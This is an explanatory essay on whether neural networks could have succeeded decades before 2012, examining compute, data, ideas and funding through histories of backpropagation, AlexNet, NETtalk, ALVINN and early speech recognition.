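# Whether neural networks could have succeeded decades earlier than they did

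## What does it mean to say neural networks could have succeeded earlier?

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and the weights determine what the program does. The program starts with random weights and adjusts them as it works through examples, so nobody sets them by hand. Neural networks now underlie most of what people call artificial intelligence, from image recognition to chatbots.

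Researchers proposed neural networks in the 1940s and 1950s and had a practical way to train networks with several layers by the 1980s, yet most of the field preferred other methods until 2012. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) puts the wait at fifty years. People disagree about whether anyone could have shortened it, in good part because they are answering different questions.

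### How a network learns

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), a short paper in Nature, described the training method that neural networks still use. The networks in the paper have a layer of input units at the bottom, a layer of output units at the top, and any number of "hidden" layers in between. In a network that reads handwritten digits, each input unit might hold the brightness of one pixel, and each of ten output units might stand for one digit.

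Training begins with a forward pass. Each unit adds up the outputs of the units below it, each multiplied by the weight of its connection, and squashes the total *x* into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula *y* = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). The output of the top layer is the network's answer. The program then calculates the error by taking half the squared difference between each output unit's actual output *y* and its desired output *d*, and summing over all output units and all examples.

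The backward pass then calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. Suppose an output unit gave *y* = 0.8 where the right answer was *d* = 1. The error changes with that output at a rate of *y* − *d* = −0.2. The squashing formula has a slope of *y*(1 − *y*) = 0.16 at that point, so the error changes with the unit's total input at a rate of −0.2 × 0.16 = −0.032. For a connection from a hidden unit with an output of 0.5, the error changes with the weight at a rate of −0.032 × 0.5 = −0.016. The minus sign means a larger weight would give a smaller error. The program then makes a small change to every weight. With a step size of 0.1, this one goes up by 0.0016.

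Earlier methods could adjust weights that feed the output directly. Hidden units were the difficulty because the training examples don't include the correct outputs for them. Backpropagation solves this by passing the rates backward through the same connections. A hidden unit's contribution to the error is the sum, over all the units it feeds, of their rates times the connecting weights. One pass backward from the output, layer by layer, gives the rate for every weight in the network.

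In one of the paper's demonstrations, a network had to detect whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical about its middle. No single input gives any evidence of symmetry, so a network without hidden units cannot learn the task. A network with two hidden units learned it after 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns. In another demonstration, a larger network trained on 100 of the 104 facts in a pair of family trees got the other four right.

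The examples are the training data. Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a network once, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number a machine does per second. Training takes roughly six FLOP per weight per example, two to compute the network's output and four to work backward from its error. The symmetry network had 17 adjustable numbers and worked through 91,200 patterns, so its training took about nine million FLOP. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019, was trained by essentially the same procedure. The pseudonymous blogger dynomight estimates that it took roughly 10²¹ FLOP, about a hundred trillion times more than the symmetry network.

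### The dates

| Year | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1958 | Frank Rosenblatt presents the perceptron, a network with one layer of trainable weights |
| 1969 | Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert publish *Perceptrons*, on the limits of such networks |
| 1986 | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularise backpropagation |
| 1989 | Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs train a network to read handwritten digits |
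| 1997 | Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber publish the LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one step at a time |
| 2012 | AlexNet, a network from the University of Toronto, wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest |
| 2017 | Google researchers publish the transformer, which relates all positions of a text to one another at once |
| 2018 | OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT, language models built on the transformer, appear |

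Some of these years mark when an idea caught on, which can be long after someone first had it. Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, credits Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa with training networks of many layers in 1965, and Seppo Linnainmaa with publishing backpropagation in 1970. Schmidhuber has a stake in this history, as he more or less concedes, since it gives his own group a prominent place. But Sara Hooker, in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), dates the invention of backpropagation even earlier, to 1963, and Rumelhart and colleagues themselves mention two independent versions of it.

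The delay is 26 years if counted from 1986, 42 if counted from 1970, and more than half a century if counted from the perceptron. Any of these delays looks avoidable because the basic design changed so little. According to the introduction that Communications of the ACM printed with the AlexNet paper, the networks of the 2010s have the same main architectural features as those of the 1980s.

### Three alternative histories

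People who say neural networks could have succeeded earlier tend to have one of three alternative histories in mind, and they often switch between them.

In the time-traveller version, someone from the future hands over the finished method. dynomight's argument about GPT-2 starts with this version. From 2004 to 2008, the fastest computer in the world was BlueGene/L, a $290 million IBM machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. By November 2005 it could do 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At that speed, the 10²¹ FLOP needed to train GPT-2 would have taken about 3.6 million seconds, or 41 days, so someone with the finished method could in theory have trained it that winter.

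The calculation assumes that the machine runs at full speed throughout, which is optimistic, but at a third of full speed the job would still take only four months. A lack of text might have been a more serious problem. A reader of the post wondered whether anyone in 2005 could have collected the 40 gigabytes of web text that GPT-2 learned from.

The claim that an old computer could have run a trained neural network is much weaker than the claim that neural networks could have succeeded earlier. In 2025 the investor Marc Andreessen pointed to a small version of Llama, Meta's language model, running on a Windows 98 PC with 128 megabytes of memory. "We could have been talking to our computers for 30 years now," he said, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Windows 98 can run Meta's Llama AI model on just 128MB*. The demonstration shows that a home computer of the late 1990s could have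 run a small model if somebody had supplied the trained weights. The PC did none of the training, which takes a forward and a backward pass for every word in the training data, while a finished network needs only about one forward pass for each word it produces.

In the better-treatment version of the question, the researchers of the day get more money or friendlier colleagues, but nobody travels through time. The pseudonymous essayist gwern, in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, doubts that this would have mattered much, arguing that if Minsky had not pointed out the perceptron's limits, someone else would have. dynomight's comparison with the moon landing gives a reason to doubt that more money would have helped much, since a large grant does less when its recipients don't know what to spend it on. In 1961 the United States knew the physics of getting to the moon and could plot a course,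 but in 2000 nobody knew how to make language models much better, what that would cost, how long it would take, or how good the result would be.

In the early-idea version, one missing idea is discovered earlier than it was. Gwern considers two cases, backpropagation in the 1950s and convolution in the 1970s. Convolution applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so the network doesn't have to learn to detect an edge separately in each place. He thinks either discovery would have sped up progress only a little, because nobody had the computing power to do much with it.

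History offers something close to a test of this. If Schmidhuber's dates are right, training in many layers and backpropagation were both in print by 1970, and no boom followed. He adds that computing was then billions of times more expensive than it is now. The test isn't clean, because by his dating another twelve years passed before anyone applied backpropagation to neural networks. This suggests that early publication did little by itself. It is harder to say what would have happened if every network researcher of the 1970s had known the method.

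### Feasible and discoverable

Imagining a time traveller who brings back a method tests its feasibility, meaning whether people of that date could have carried it out once they had it. Imagining that neural networks had been treated better mostly tests discoverability, meaning whether people could have found the method and recognised its worth unaided. If a single idea had arrived early, people would still have had to find the rest of the method and see what it was good for. A method can be feasible for years before it is discoverable, and much of the disagreement about neural networks is about how long that gap was.

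gwern thinks it was wide, and calls the reason a Catch-22. With the right techniques, he says, researchers could have produced impressive results on existing supercomputers years before they did, and those results would have justified the expense. But finding the right techniques meant running many prototypes that failed, and no one would hand over a supercomputer for a long series of failures. The way out came when computing got so cheap that people with almost no funding could afford to fail over and over. This seems right as an account of the incentives. It is an argument from plausibility, however, with no measurement behind it of how many failures the search required. Its boldest conclusion is also about decades: gwern denies that there is any history in which neural networks win in the 1970s. Someone could accept all of this and still think that 2012 might have been 2005.

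dynomight proposes a case that falls between the finished recipe and no help at all. Civilisation collapses, and after a thousand years the survivors' descendants rebuild the technology of 2005. They remember nothing about language models except one sentence, which says that 10²¹ FLOP is enough to train a useful statistical model on huge amounts of text. Would they wait for the computers of 2018? dynomight calls it debatable but guesses that they would get there sooner than we did. If that guess is correct, part of what people lacked in 2005 was the knowledge that there was anything to find.

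### What counts as success

"Succeeded", like "could have", can mean several things. The least demanding meaning is being useful in a narrow product, which neural networks achieved in the 1990s. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM) that Bell Labs' digit reader went into commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996, after field trials. LeCun's system at one point read more than a tenth of all cheques deposited in the United States, according to a book by Cade Metz quoted in the journalist Timothy B. Lee's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* (Understanding AI).

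A stricter definition of success is beating rival methods on a hard public test, which AlexNet did in 2012. Its five best guesses included the right label for 85 percent of the images, ten percentage points better than the previous year's winner, which used a technique called the support vector machine. The strictest definition is producing a general language model, a single program that handles many tasks in ordinary text. Such models date from 2018 onward.

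The answer depends heavily on how we define success. Suppose a time traveller arrived at Bell Labs in 1995 with full knowledge of how later networks work. If success means a useful product, the visit would achieve almost nothing, because the cheque reader was already about a year from the market.

If success means winning something like ImageNet, the networks of the 1990s were too small. The one LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 weights, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million. According to Understanding AI, no chip of the early 1990s came near the power AlexNet needed, and even with a supercomputer LeCun would have lacked the images. If success means training GPT-2, it was not feasible in 1995. A machine a hundred times slower than BlueGene/L would have needed eleven years for the training run, and no computer in 1995 was even that fast.

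So for the same visitor in the same year, success had practically happened already, was probably out of reach, or was certainly out of reach, depending on what counts as success. Much of the talk of a delay of decades uses the early feasibility of the cheque reader to suggest that the success of the language model could have come earlier.

### What may have held the field back

Six candidates come up again and again: ideas, computing, data, know-how, sociology and funding.

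*Ten Hard Problems* blames the delay partly on a mistaken idea, a misapplied piece of statistical theory that led researchers to expect large networks to overfit, or memorise their examples without learning anything general. The field therefore kept its networks small. Rumelhart and colleagues had reported in 1986 that a few extra connections helped a network avoid getting stuck during training. This was at least a hint in favour of larger networks, though it didn't address overfitting.

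Computing power was plainly lacking. The Nobel Prize's *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024) reports that when the physicist John Hopfield published his own type of network in 1982, he used 30 units with 435 connections, and a version with 100 units was too much for his computer. Hooker argues that the type of machine mattered too. Ordinary processors could not move data to and from memory fast enough to train networks of many layers. Graphics processors (GPUs) could, but they existed because people wanted better video games, so on her account the timing owed a good deal to luck.

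Data means enough examples, with labels where the task needs them. Know-how is practical skill that people learn from each other and rarely publish, such as judging how large the starting weights should be. Sociology is about whom the field takes seriously. For decades the leading departments favoured symbolic AI, which uses handwritten rules and logic, over connectionism, which uses neural networks that learn. Haigh found no discussion of networks in the AI textbooks of the 1980s. Funding determines which researchers can pursue their ideas.

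Success may not have had a single true cause among these. If it needed several of them together, it could come only once the last one arrived. Convolutional networks trained by backpropagation existed by 1989. Nvidia announced CUDA, the software that opened its graphics chips to other uses, in 2006, and ImageNet's images came out in 2009. AlexNet used all three, so it could not have been built before 2009 even if the networks had existed by 1979 or Nvidia had announced CUDA in 1996.

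Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet project, describes 2012 as the moment when neural networks, big data and GPU computing converged. Andrej Karpathy, in *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, wonders what could have produced AlexNet ten years earlier and finds it hard to name any one thing. He credits thousands of engineers who improved chips, hard drives, image search and online labour markets, most of whom weren't thinking about neural networks.

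The last-to-arrive rule is too strict because the ingredients can partly substitute for one another. A rich laboratory can buy a supercomputer instead of waiting for cheap chips, and a better method can learn from fewer examples. Progress on one ingredient can also speed up progress on the others. In dynomight's account of language models, cheaper computing let more people run experiments, and promising results drew in researchers and money, which led to more ideas and better results. So removing one limit in 1995 might have changed very little by 1997 but quite a lot by 2005.

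## What do the field's pioneers say held it back?

The people who built neural networks most often blame a shortage of computing power and data. Geoffrey Hinton, a co-author of both the 1986 backpropagation paper and the AlexNet paper, made this case in a 2012 online course. Most serious machine-learning researchers had given up on backpropagation by the late 1990s, and Hinton told his students that the popular explanation, that it couldn't make good use of many layers, was largely wrong. He said computers had been thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small. Researchers had also started deep networks with weights that were typically too small, so the error signal tended to die out on its way back through the layers.

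He later gave a longer list with bigger numbers, which Gao repeats for students in *A brief history of deep learning*. In this version, labelled datasets had been thousands of times too small and computers millions of times too slow. Researchers had also set the initial weights "in a stupid way" and used the wrong non-linearity, or squashing function.

### Why the numbers grew

The computing shortfall grew about a thousandfold between the two lists, though the old computers hadn't changed. A computer is only too slow for a particular job, and in 2012 Hinton meant the scale at which backpropagation would "really shine". That scale kept rising. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the AlexNet paper by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, said that faster GPUs and bigger datasets alone should improve its results. By 2015 better hardware, more layers and other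 advances had cut the error rate by a further factor of three.

Hinton's jump from thousands to millions is less surprising in light of Schmidhuber's rule of thumb, which estimates that computing has become ten times cheaper every five years since 1941. At that rate, it became a thousand times cheaper between 1997 and 2012, and a million times cheaper between 1986 and 2016. Hinton could have reached the larger figure just by counting from the 1986 backpropagation paper to a few years after 2012.

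LeCun's *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019), a paper for a conference of chip designers, gives speeds that imply a bigger jump for AlexNet. A typical research workstation of the 1990s did about 10 million FLOP/s, and the GPUs of the revival each did about a trillion. AlexNet trained on two GPUs, which together were about 200,000 times as fast as the workstation.

The figures for growth in data vary just as much, depending on which datasets are compared. Before the big new collections, labelled image datasets held tens of thousands of pictures. AlexNet's 1.2 million training images are 120 times as many as a set of 10,000, and the 15 million in the whole of ImageNet are 1,500 times as many.

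None of these multipliers applies to the cheque reader. LeCun says a simple digit-reading network could take weeks to train on those workstations, but the cheque reader still reached the market.

### What else they blame

Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever write in a prologue to the 2017 reprint of their paper that deep networks had needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation". In the epilogue they call ImageNet the "essential missing ingredient", which seems to rank data above computation.

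LeCun lists four reasons why neural networks lost popularity in the mid-1990s: computers were slow, few tasks justified the cost of collecting many labels, flexible neural network software took a lot of effort to write, and many institutions were reluctant to share their software. He and his colleague Léon Bottou began writing their own system in 1987, but it became open source only in 2002, as they were leaving AT&T. By then, he says, few people were interested.

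LeCun also thinks slow hardware kept people from having certain ideas. From the 1950s to the 1980s, most networks used units that were either on or off, because multiplication was slow and such units need only addition. Backpropagation needs units whose output changes smoothly. He says these became practical only when workstations approached a million multiply-and-add steps per second.

An example in Hinton's course lecture doesn't fit this view well. He, Rumelhart and Williams came up with backpropagation in 1981, tried it on one problem, got poor results and abandoned it. In 1985 he tried it again and it worked pretty well. Faster machines may have helped by then, but by his account the main problem was that they had given up too soon.

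In Lex Fridman's 2020 podcast *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever said that "the ideas were all there", but the field lacked labelled data, computing power, and enough conviction to combine them with the ideas. He didn't blame the doubters, because neural networks weren't the best method for almost anything and it was "pretty rational" to conclude that they had no traction.

Neural networks already worked well on some tasks before 2012. LeCun describes record-breaking results in labelling the parts of an image and in detecting pedestrians, which most vision researchers ignored at the time. Schmidhuber's group won three handwriting competitions with an LSTM in 2009.

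Hinton is more critical of the doubters. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he says that AI researchers basically refused to let people publish work on neural networks in their journals. He compares them to the geologists who dismissed continental drift despite matching fossils and soils on both sides of the Atlantic. He says AI researchers similarly dismissed the evidence of the brain, a neural network that plainly learns to do complicated things.

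The comparison overstates the evidence for the networks of the time. Fossils were evidence for the claim that geologists rejected, but the brain shows only that some kind of network can learn complicated things, not that backpropagation can train one to do so. Two days after the interview, Hinton himself called backpropagation an implausible theory of how the brain works, in *Transcript of Nobel Prize lecture* (2024).

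### How old were the ideas?

Schmidhuber agrees with Sutskever that the ideas already existed. Under the heading "It's the Hardware, Stupid!", he attributes the recent breakthroughs to algorithms from the last millennium running on better machines.

The AlexNet paper fits this explanation poorly. It ranks a change to the units as the most important of the network's unusual features. The new units, called rectified linear units, output their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In a test on small images, a network of these units reached the target error rate six times faster than one with traditional units, which squash their input into a fixed range. The paper says that experiments with such large networks would not have been possible with traditional units. The network also relied on dropout, then a recent method, which switches off a random half of the hidden units in some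 layers each time the network sees a training example.

Schmidhuber dates rectified units to 1969 and traces dropout to an older method, the stochastic delta rule. He may well be right about the dates, but the 1969 formula did little for image recognition until somebody put it into a large network and saw how much faster the network learned. The ideas were all in the literature, but they were much less a part of what researchers were doing.

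All of these people have a stake in how this question is answered. If the main ideas existed by 1991 and only the hardware was missing, much of the credit goes to Schmidhuber's group. Hinton told the author Martin Ford that he had received too much credit for backpropagation, but if computers were to blame, he was right to stick with it. LeCun worked at Facebook and argues in his paper that deep learning needs specialised chips. Their agreement about hardware is still some evidence, since Schmidhuber disputes much of the usual account of who invented what, but it is weaker because none of them loses anything by blaming hardware.

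Sutskever said again in November 2025, in Dwarkesh Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, that computing was the bottleneck of the 1990s. People had pretty good ideas, he said, but only enough computing power for very small demonstrations, which convinced nobody. But he also argued that later breakthroughs needed surprisingly little hardware. AlexNet used two GPUs, and no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs from 2017, which he thought might equal two current ones.

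Sutskever was defending his own company, Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $3 billion. Patel pointed out that OpenAI reportedly spent $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. Two GPUs also sound like very little only because chips have improved for decades. Patel objected, too, that the transformer didn't become famous immediately, and that people adopted it as results with more and more computing showed its value. Sutskever agreed. So building the first version of something can take much less hardware than finding out how good it is.

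### Was the pretraining of 2006 necessary?

The pioneers differ most over pretraining, a method that Hinton's group introduced in 2006. The first layer learns patterns in unlabelled data, the next layer learns patterns in the first layer's activity, and so on. The researchers then add an output layer and use backpropagation with labelled examples to adjust the whole network. The layers came from restricted Boltzmann machines, a simplified version of a network that Hinton had helped invent in the 1980s.

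LeCun presents this as part of a deliberate effort to get the field interested in neural networks again. Around 2003 he, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montréal began a series of projects, workshops and summer schools with money from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. LeCun says the new results had won back enough researchers by 2007. In 2009 two of Hinton's students used pretraining to beat existing methods at recognising fragments of speech sounds.

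AlexNet then won without any pretraining. Hinton addressed this in his Nobel lecture by calling restricted Boltzmann machines "historical enzymes". He said they helped researchers move from believing that deep networks would never work to seeing that they could, and after that nobody needed them. He had just won the prize partly for Boltzmann machines, and the analogy gives them a place in the history of a technology that no longer uses them. 3:16 AM's *About that Nobel Prize in Physics…* objects that they play no real role in AI as we know it today.

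Schmidhuber says he had used much the same pretraining approach in 1991, with networks that passed only unexpected inputs up to the next level. He reports that by 1993 his system could solve tasks that needed more than a thousand successive steps of computation. If he is right that it was the same idea, this is evidence that a lack of pretraining was not what held the field back, because no boom followed in the 1990s.

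Sutskever's change of mind didn't depend on pretraining either. In 2010 James Martens trained a ten-layer network from scratch with a new optimisation method. Sutskever connected this with how quickly people recognise objects. They can do it in about a tenth of a second, which gives a neuron time to fire only about ten times, so he reasoned that ten layers should be enough for a machine too. Pretraining may still have mattered by keeping people in the field until then, which is roughly what Hinton and LeCun say.

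### What they said before they knew the outcome

Hinton gave a different explanation before AlexNet. In a 2007 talk at Google, transcribed on VoiceTube, he said backpropagation was limited because it could learn only from labelled data and a label contains little information. In his abstract for another talk, *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, he wrote that deep networks fell out of favour because researchers couldn't easily get enough labels and found it difficult to optimise the weights really well. He wrote that pretraining could overcome both problems.

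He went further in *How to learn an object recognition system with millions of parameters*, another abstract from before AlexNet. The human object recognition system has about a trillion connections, and he thought computer vision would probably need a similar number of weights to compete. In his view, no one could label enough pictures to train that many weights, so it was "necessary" to learn useful features from unlabelled examples.

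This was a reasonable argument. Picking one of 1,000 categories gives about 10 bits of information, so AlexNet's 1.2 million labels supplied about 12 million bits for 60 million weights. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, who built AlexNet, agreed that this was too little to prevent considerable overfitting. Labels were enough once they used dropout and trained on shifted and mirrored pieces of each picture, which multiplied the examples by 2,048, though many of the new ones were nearly the same.

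Five years later, they wrote in their prologue that many researchers had "incorrectly" concluded that it was too difficult to train a deep network from random weights. They didn't mention that Hinton himself had been offering pretraining as the way around that difficulty. He had consistently said that labels were scarce, but the proposed solution changed from learning without labels to collecting far more of them.

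Hinton's view in the 1980s was even further from the later lists. In *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines* (1985), Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski expected networks to get their power from hardware with a great many parallel connections, and looked for ways to use those connections efficiently. In his Nobel lecture, Hinton recalls two main problems from this work, which were how to stop a network settling on a poor interpretation of its input and how to get it to learn its own weights. Both problems called for a better method. He and Sejnowski were completely convinced that they had discovered how the brain works, but their networks were much too slow when large, and Hinton took another 17 years to find a practical version.

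In 1995, Larry Jackel, who ran LeCun's department at Bell Labs, bet that by 2000 someone would have a theory of why big networks trained with backpropagation do well on large datasets. Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of support vector machines, bet that nobody would, and that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks at all. Hinton showed the written bets to his students in 2012 and said both men were wrong, because the real limits were the size of computers and datasets.

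Jackel's group did care about speed, however. It spent a decade designing chips for neural networks, and according to LeCun, one of them, ANNA, could run a realistic digit-reading network about 500 times faster than the best workstations. But ANNA sped up running networks, and the computing power that Hinton later said was missing was mostly needed to train them.

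## Why did the early working systems not scale up?

By the mid-1990s neural networks had read English text aloud, steered a van down a highway, read cheques for banks and, in IBM's TD-Gammon, played strong backgammon. These networks were tiny compared with AlexNet, which had 60 million weights. The cheque reader had tens of thousands, the text reader had fewer than 20,000 and the best-known version of the van's network had fewer than 4,000. One could therefore argue that the delay was avoidable, because networks a hundred times larger might have done far more and somebody should have built them.

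The argument holds only if size was what limited these systems. For reading aloud, driving and speech recognition, researchers left good records of what happened when they changed the network's size, the amount of data or the method.

### NETtalk

*Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) describes NETtalk, a network that turned written English into phonemes, the basic sounds of speech. It took in seven letters at a time and learned to output the phoneme for the middle one. The three letters on each side supplied context, which matters because, for example, *c* usually sounds like *s* before *e*.

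Each of the seven positions had 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries. These 203 inputs fed 80 hidden units, which fed 26 outputs. Twenty-one outputs represented features of a sound, such as where in the mouth the speaker forms it, and the other five represented stress and syllable boundaries. The program chose the phoneme whose features best matched the output. The network had 18,629 weights.

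One training text was a transcript of 1,024 words spoken by a first-grade child. Early in training, the network's speech sounded like babbling because it used the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant. After ten passes through the text its speech was understandable, and after 50 it got 95 percent of the phonemes right. On the child's next 439 words, which were not used in training, it got 78 percent right.

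A version with 120 hidden units learned the 1,000 most common English words with 98 percent accuracy. It then got 77 percent of the phonemes right across a dictionary of 20,012 words, and 90 percent after five training passes through it.

At ninety percent accuracy per letter, NETtalk would get only about half the dictionary's words entirely right if its errors fell at random, because the words average about seven letters. A commercial product called DECtalk already did the same job with a table of common and irregular words and a set of rules for the rest. Sejnowski and Rosenberg also used DECtalk to turn NETtalk's phonemes into sound for their demonstrations.

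Still, larger versions of NETtalk did better. Without hidden units, the network never got past 82 percent on the 1,000 common words. With them, widening the window from seven letters to eleven raised the score from 95 to 97.5 percent. Sejnowski and Rosenberg wrote that their computers limited them to small networks. On a VAX 11/780, a minicomputer of the time, a network of 10,000 weights could learn from about two letters per second. At that rate, the five passes through the dictionary would have taken about twelve days.

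### The decision trees catch up

A method that needed much less computation did about as well as NETtalk, which weakens the argument from early successes. In *A Comparison of ID3 and Backpropagation for English Text-to-Speech Mapping*, Dietterich, Hild and Bakiri repeated the NETtalk experiment and ran ID3, a program that builds decision trees, on the same task. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the next letter is an *e*. At each branch, ID3 picks the question that gives the most information about the answer. It needed 26 trees, one for each of NETtalk's outputs.

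Both methods learned from 1,000 dictionary words and were tested on 1,000 others. A letter counted as correct only if both its phoneme and its stress were right. At first the network was clearly better, with 70.6 percent of letters correct against 65.6 percent for the trees, and the gap persisted in four repetitions with other words.

Dietterich and colleagues then tried to find out why. They suspected that the trees had memorised their training words, but three standard remedies for this didn't help. Another possibility was that the network benefited from having all its outputs share the same hidden units, which separate trees can't do. To test this, they trained 26 small networks with one output each. These did slightly worse than the single network, so sharing did help. But if sharing explained the gap, the small networks' mistakes should have been more like the trees' than the single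 network's were, and they were less like them.

The explanation that held up was that the network picked up statistics the trees missed. Each tree outputs only yes or no, and the phoneme and stress that best match 26 such outputs may hardly ever occur together in English. The network's graded outputs in effect already carried information about which combinations are common. Dietterich and colleagues gave both methods this information directly by allowing only combinations that appeared in the training words. They then added a list of common letter pairs and their pronunciations in the training words.

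| How the program chose the final sound | Trees: letters right | Network: letters right | Trees: whole words right | Network: whole words right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any legal combination | 65.6% | 70.6% | 9.6% | 13.6% |
| Only combinations seen in training | 70.1% | 71.5% | 13.0% | 14.3% |
| Common letter pairs as well | 73.3% | 73.7% | 17.2% | 18.5% |

The differences in the last row are not statistically significant. ID3 was also much faster and easier to use, so the researchers could keep improving the setup. The trees got 64.8 percent of whole words right with a 15-letter window, a better code for the outputs, the sounds of neighbouring letters as extra input and 19,003 training words. Part of that gain may come from a simplified set of stresses. Human judges rated the trees' pronunciations significantly better than those from DECtalk's rules.

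Dietterich and colleagues couldn't test a similar setup with backpropagation because it would have needed too much computing. A network might have done as well or better with the same help, but anyone who wanted a working text reader at the time had good reason to choose decision trees.

Their experiments also show that a larger network would have gained little. Going from 40 hidden units to 160 raised the share of correct letters from 67.0 to 70.7 percent, while going from 200 training words to 800 raised it from 61.1 to 70.9 percent. Quadrupling the words therefore helped more than quadrupling the units, but English has a limited number of words. Sejnowski and Rosenberg estimated that their whole dictionary, including pronunciations, took up nearly two million bits, and that each weight needed about four bits of precision. Half a million weights would then have been enough to memorise the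 dictionary, and a network larger than that would have had little left to learn from this task.

### A van steered by four hidden units

ALVINN steered the Navlab, Carnegie Mellon University's self-driving test van. The original network, which Pomerleau described in *ALVINN*, had 1,217 inputs, most from a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and nearly all the rest from a laser range finder. The inputs fed 29 hidden units, which fed 46 outputs, 45 of them for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. That makes about 36,700 weights.

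Collecting enough real pictures looked impractical, so Pomerleau wrote a program that drew 1,200 artificial ones. After 40 passes through them, the network could drive the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second, which is slower than walking. The university's conventional vision software drove the same course about as accurately at twice the speed, though on a more powerful computer. The network's big advantage was that, once the picture generator existed, backpropagation trained it in half an hour, while the conventional software had taken many months of programming and tuning.

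ALVINN then became much better and much smaller. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports that the camera alone was enough for following a road, so ALVINN no longer needed the range finder. The version that Pomerleau describes in *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving* had 960 inputs, four hidden units and 30 outputs. Lecture slides by Interactive Systems Labs, titled *ALVINN*, give its size as 3,994 weights, about a ninth of the original number. It drove at up to 55 miles per hour and went as far as 22 miles without anyone intervening.

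The improvement came largely from a better way of training. Pomerleau taught the network while a person drove, using the driver's steering as the correct answer. But a good driver stays in the middle of the lane, so the network got no examples of how to get back there after a mistake. To supply them, Pomerleau used software to shift and rotate each camera picture, making 14 more that showed the road as it would look from slightly different positions. He then calculated the right steering for each. The 15 pictures went into a store of 200, replacing older ones in a way that kept left and right turns in balance. After each update, the network trained once on all 200.

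Each cycle took about two and a half seconds, and about 100 cycles were enough, so the van learned a new road in roughly four minutes. Pomerleau used a paved bike path to test how much each part of the method mattered. A network trained only on the raw pictures soon drove off the right-hand side, because its training had ended with a long right turn. With shifted pictures added, it stayed on the path but averaged 29 centimetres right of centre. With the store of older pictures added as well, the average offset fell to under three centimetres.

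### One network per road

A network trained this way could drive on only one kind of road. Pomerleau trained separate networks for a dirt road, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a lined highway because he found this more efficient than training a single network for all of them. He also had to work out how to switch between them, for example by tracking the van's position on a map.

Even on a single road, the network could learn to rely on the wrong feature. On one dirt track it relied mainly on a ditch on the right. When the van came back the other way, the ditch was on the left, and the van swerved from side to side. Rare events were also a problem, because a four-minute training run contains few passing cars, if any, and the network might steer erratically when one appeared. Pomerleau (1992), in *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, addressed this by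 adding simulated versions of such events to the training pictures. A network trained on two miles of highway then drove 21.2 miles.

All these troubles come from too little training data. In a typical training run, ALVINN learned from about 100 real camera pictures and altered copies of them. Engineers at NVIDIA tried the same basic approach in 2016 with a network of about 250,000 weights and about 72 hours of recorded driving. That was about 1,000 times as much driving and about 60 times as many weights as the small ALVINN, but only about seven times as many weights as the original ALVINN.

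ALVINN's shortage of data was partly a choice. Driving labels were easy to collect, because every minute of human driving supplied more, but the training method discarded old images. This made some sense while retraining on a new road took only four minutes, but it meant that ALVINN never accumulated the varied data that might have made a larger network worthwhile.

Pomerleau himself gave up on the network. His colleague Todd Jochem recalls in Crowe's *Back to the Future* (2015) that by late 1994 Pomerleau had pushed ALVINN about as far as it could go, and felt that its training speed and performance would keep it from handling all roads, weather and light. After having an idea while driving through a snowstorm in the Rocky Mountains, he wrote a replacement called RALPH in a few months.

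RALPH was not a neural network. According to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Rapidly Adapting Lateral Position Handler*, it sampled the camera image, worked out how the road curved, and then how far the van was from the centre of the lane. It could use lane markings, road edges, ruts or even the car in front. In the summer of 1995 it steered a minivan for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles from Pittsburgh to San Diego, using a single computer equivalent to a 486 PC. Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015) notes that Pomerleau and Jochem had to take the wheel in conditions such as new, unmarked road surfaces, low sun and shadows.

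Hostility to neural networks can hardly explain why ALVINN was dropped, since the person who dropped it had also built it. But RALPH's success is weak evidence about whether hand-written software could have handled the rest of driving, because RALPH only had to keep a vehicle in its lane, a task simple enough for a programmer to break into steps.

### Speech recognition, where size did help

In the late 1990s, a group at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley ran an experiment close to the one needed to test the argument from early successes. They kept one simple network design and enlarged both the network and its training set. The task was Broadcast News, a US government test of transcribing radio and television news.

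The networks had a single hidden layer. Their input described a short stretch of sound, divided into nine frames, and their 54 outputs stood for different speech sounds. Other software then turned these outputs into words. The usual score is the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words per hundred words actually spoken. Ellis (1998), in *Broadcast News*, a set of slides, gives these results:

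| Hidden units | Hours of speech | Training time | Word error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 37 | 4 days | 38.6% |
| 4,000 | 74 | 7 days | 35.3% |
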